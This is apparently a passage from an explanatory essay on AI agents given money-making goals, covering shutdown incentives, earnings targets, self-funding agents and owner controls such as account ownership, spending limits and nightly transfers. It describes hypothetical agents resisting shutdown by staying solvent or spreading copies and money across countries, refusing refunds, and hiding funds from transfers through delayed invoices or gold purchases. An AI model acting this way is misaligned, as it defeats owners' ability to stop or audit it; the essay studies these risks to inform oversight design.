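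Thorstad objects to the counting argument with an example he calls Dreamland. In it, a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep in different ways. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then designers could easily remove the danger by adding such a network. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents want, and the argument about shutdown has the same weakness.

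He also objects that an agent acts on its own reward function, regardless of what would be optimal under others. A shopper who loves item A buys it today, even though waiting would be better under 18 other rankings. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Counting reward functions is most useful as a warning to designers who know little about what they have built.

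An agent that wants the highest balance at the end of the year has a reason to avoid shutdown, regardless of how many other reward functions would also give it one. If it expects to make $40 a day and its owner switches it off with 100 days left, it ends the year $4,000 short of what it expected. Whether it would try to avoid shutdown depends on what else it values and what it can do.

### Earn $10,000 and stop

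If the trouble comes from a goal without a limit, the simplest remedy is to add one. For example, two equally capable agents might run identical shops. One, the target agent, must earn $10,000 and stop, while the other, the maximiser, must make its balance as large as possible. At first they would behave alike, looking for cheap suppliers and popular products.

An agent that maximises its money and an agent that aims for $10,000 make different choices even before they reach that amount, because they treat risk differently. Suppose each has $9,000 and time for one more deal. A safe deal brings in $1,000. A risky deal is equally likely to gain $5,000 or lose $1,000. The maximiser takes the risky deal because it would end with $11,000 on average, compared with $10,000 from the safe deal. The target agent takes the safe deal because it is then certain to reach $10,000.

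The target agent sometimes takes more risk than the maximiser. Suppose each has $5,000 and the only remaining deal offers a 40 per cent chance of doubling its money and a 60 per cent chance of losing it all. The maximiser refuses because accepting would leave it with $4,000 on average. The target agent accepts because it has no other way to reach $10,000. Having a target also doesn't make an agent honest. If a $3 refund would reduce its balance from $10,000 to $9,997, the target agent has a stronger reason than the maximiser to refuse, because paying the refund would make it miss its target.

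After earning $10,000, the maximiser carries on and may open a second shop or buy more computing power, while the target agent closes its shop. But the target agent can't be completely sure that it has finished, because a customer might dispute a payment next week or the bank might have made an error. Bostrom makes this point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again, and it would never stop if checking had no downside for it.

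Suppose the target agent has a 10 per cent chance of ending up short if it stops at exactly $10,000, and each extra $500 halves that chance. A reserve of $500 cuts it to 5 per cent, $1,000 to 2.5 per cent and $5,000 to about 0.01 per cent, but no reserve is large enough to cut it to zero. If the agent's only goal is to minimise that chance, another $500 is always an improvement, so it behaves like the maximiser.

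A small penalty for earning more is enough to prevent this. If earning another $500 is penalized as much as a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance of failure, the agent stops with a reserve of $3,000, because the next $500 would reduce that chance by less than 0.08 points. A deadline can have the same effect. In Gallow's example, an AI whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard anything, because hoarding would delay the milk.

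A better instruction is therefore to stop the first time the account shows $10,000, even if the owner later has to return some of the money. The owner can write a short program that reads the balance and ends the run, so stopping doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The owner bears the risk of a disputed payment, but a dispute will usually cost less than an agent that never stops.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

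A money objective becomes harder to limit if the agent needs money to keep running. A self-funding agent pays for its own computing from what it earns, and stops when it runs out of money. Bostrom argues that an agent with plans for the future has an instrumental reason to stay in existence, since it can then help to carry them out. A self-funding agent must stay solvent to do so, and would therefore need to earn money even if its only goal were to identify birds from photographs.

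It would also want a reserve. Suppose that, after paying for computing, its balance rises by $10 on 55 per cent of days and falls by $10 on the rest. If it starts with S dollars, the chance that it ever goes broke is

(0.45 / 0.55)^(S/10)

The risk is 37 per cent for an agent that starts with $50, 13 per cent with $100 and 1.8 per cent with $200. More money always lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

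Many of the agents in earlier trials would have run out of money if they had paid for their own model use. The Stockholm café's model fees equalled or exceeded its sales on many days. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, the average agent would have used up its $300 after about two days, assuming its model costs were spread evenly.

Bankruptcy therefore automatically shuts down agents that are bad at business. It does nothing to stop agents that earn well, and it tends to keep whichever ones earn the most, however they do it. Suppose half of a large group of agents pay every refund and have a 20 per cent chance of going broke each month, while the other half refuse refunds and have a 10 per cent chance. After a year, about 80 per cent of the surviving agents are ones that refuse refunds. Bankruptcy has changed the group much as training the agents to make money would have, although nobody trained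 them to do so.

In its first account of the office shop, Anthropic called an AI that could upgrade itself and make money on its own "a striking new actor in economic and political life." It cautioned that, in the near term, criminals and others could use AIs that reliably make money to fund their activities. In the longer term, more autonomous AIs might have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

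The office vending machines of 2025 had far less independence than that. Their agents chose what to buy, but a person had to approve the final step of a purchase, and people restocked the machines. Andon Labs could change an agent's model or shut it down. Bankruptcy was not a real threat either, despite Claudius's instructions, since the newsroom trial continued after the shop's balance fell below zero.

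One of these agents came to believe it was nearly insolvent. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, had offered everything for $1 during a "happy hour", including a Tesla Cybertruck. When somebody asked whether the business could afford this, it calculated that the orders would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It sent Andon Labs an urgent message asking whether to revise the orders, and then cancelled them. It asked its owner for help, whereas an agent determined above all to survive might have hidden the problem or looked for money elsewhere. Asking was easy, though, because the owner was available to answer.

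An agent that earns its own money might not have to ask anyone for funds to keep running. An owner who pays for an agent's computing can stop it by not paying the next bill, but not if the agent pays the bill itself. Somebody would then have to freeze its account or get the computing company to cut it off. Both are simple if the agent has one bank account and one supplier, but much harder if it has spread its money and copies of itself across several countries.

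### Who controls the account

The owner can settle much of this before the agent starts earning money. The most important choice is who owns the account. If the owner does, and the agent only has permission to make payments from it, the owner can withdraw that permission regardless of the agent's goals. The agent should also be unable to open other accounts or take customers' payments through them. Otherwise it could still have money to spend after the owner freezes the original account.

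Spending limits cap the damage an agent can do before anyone notices. A limit on each purchase isn't enough, because an agent with an $80 limit can split a $400 order into five. A limit on total daily spending prevents this. Some purchases need approval at any price, especially those in the fourth premise, which are computing power, hired labour and attempts to influence officials or the public. A shop rarely needs to rent servers, so a rule against it rarely inconveniences the owner, and it blocks one of the main ways an agent could become harder to stop.

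Human approval of final purchases stopped the $5 MacBook sale at one of the office machines. Andon Labs plans to keep a person involved in high-stakes decisions until it trusts its models and controls to withstand such tricks. But a person who approves hundreds of orders a day will eventually stop reading them, so it helps if small routine purchases go through automatically.

An earnings cap can limit what the agent tries to earn or what it is allowed to keep. The $10,000 target limits what the agent tries to earn, so the owner gives up any profit beyond it. To limit what the agent keeps, the bank can transfer everything above a set amount, such as $2,000, to the owner each night. The shop can then earn any amount for its owner, while the agent never controls more than $2,000 overnight. This cap has to leave enough to pay suppliers, and a shop that stocks up for Christmas may need a higher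 one in November.

A nightly transfer also gives the owner some evidence about the agent's motives. An agent that earns for its owner has no reason to avoid the transfer, but one that wants money for itself or its own project could try to do so by delaying invoices until after midnight, paying a friendly supplier months in advance, or buying gold bars and recording them as stock. An honest manager might also pay early to get a discount, so one odd payment proves little. If the balance keeps dropping to just under $2,000 shortly before midnight, the owner should find out where the money went.
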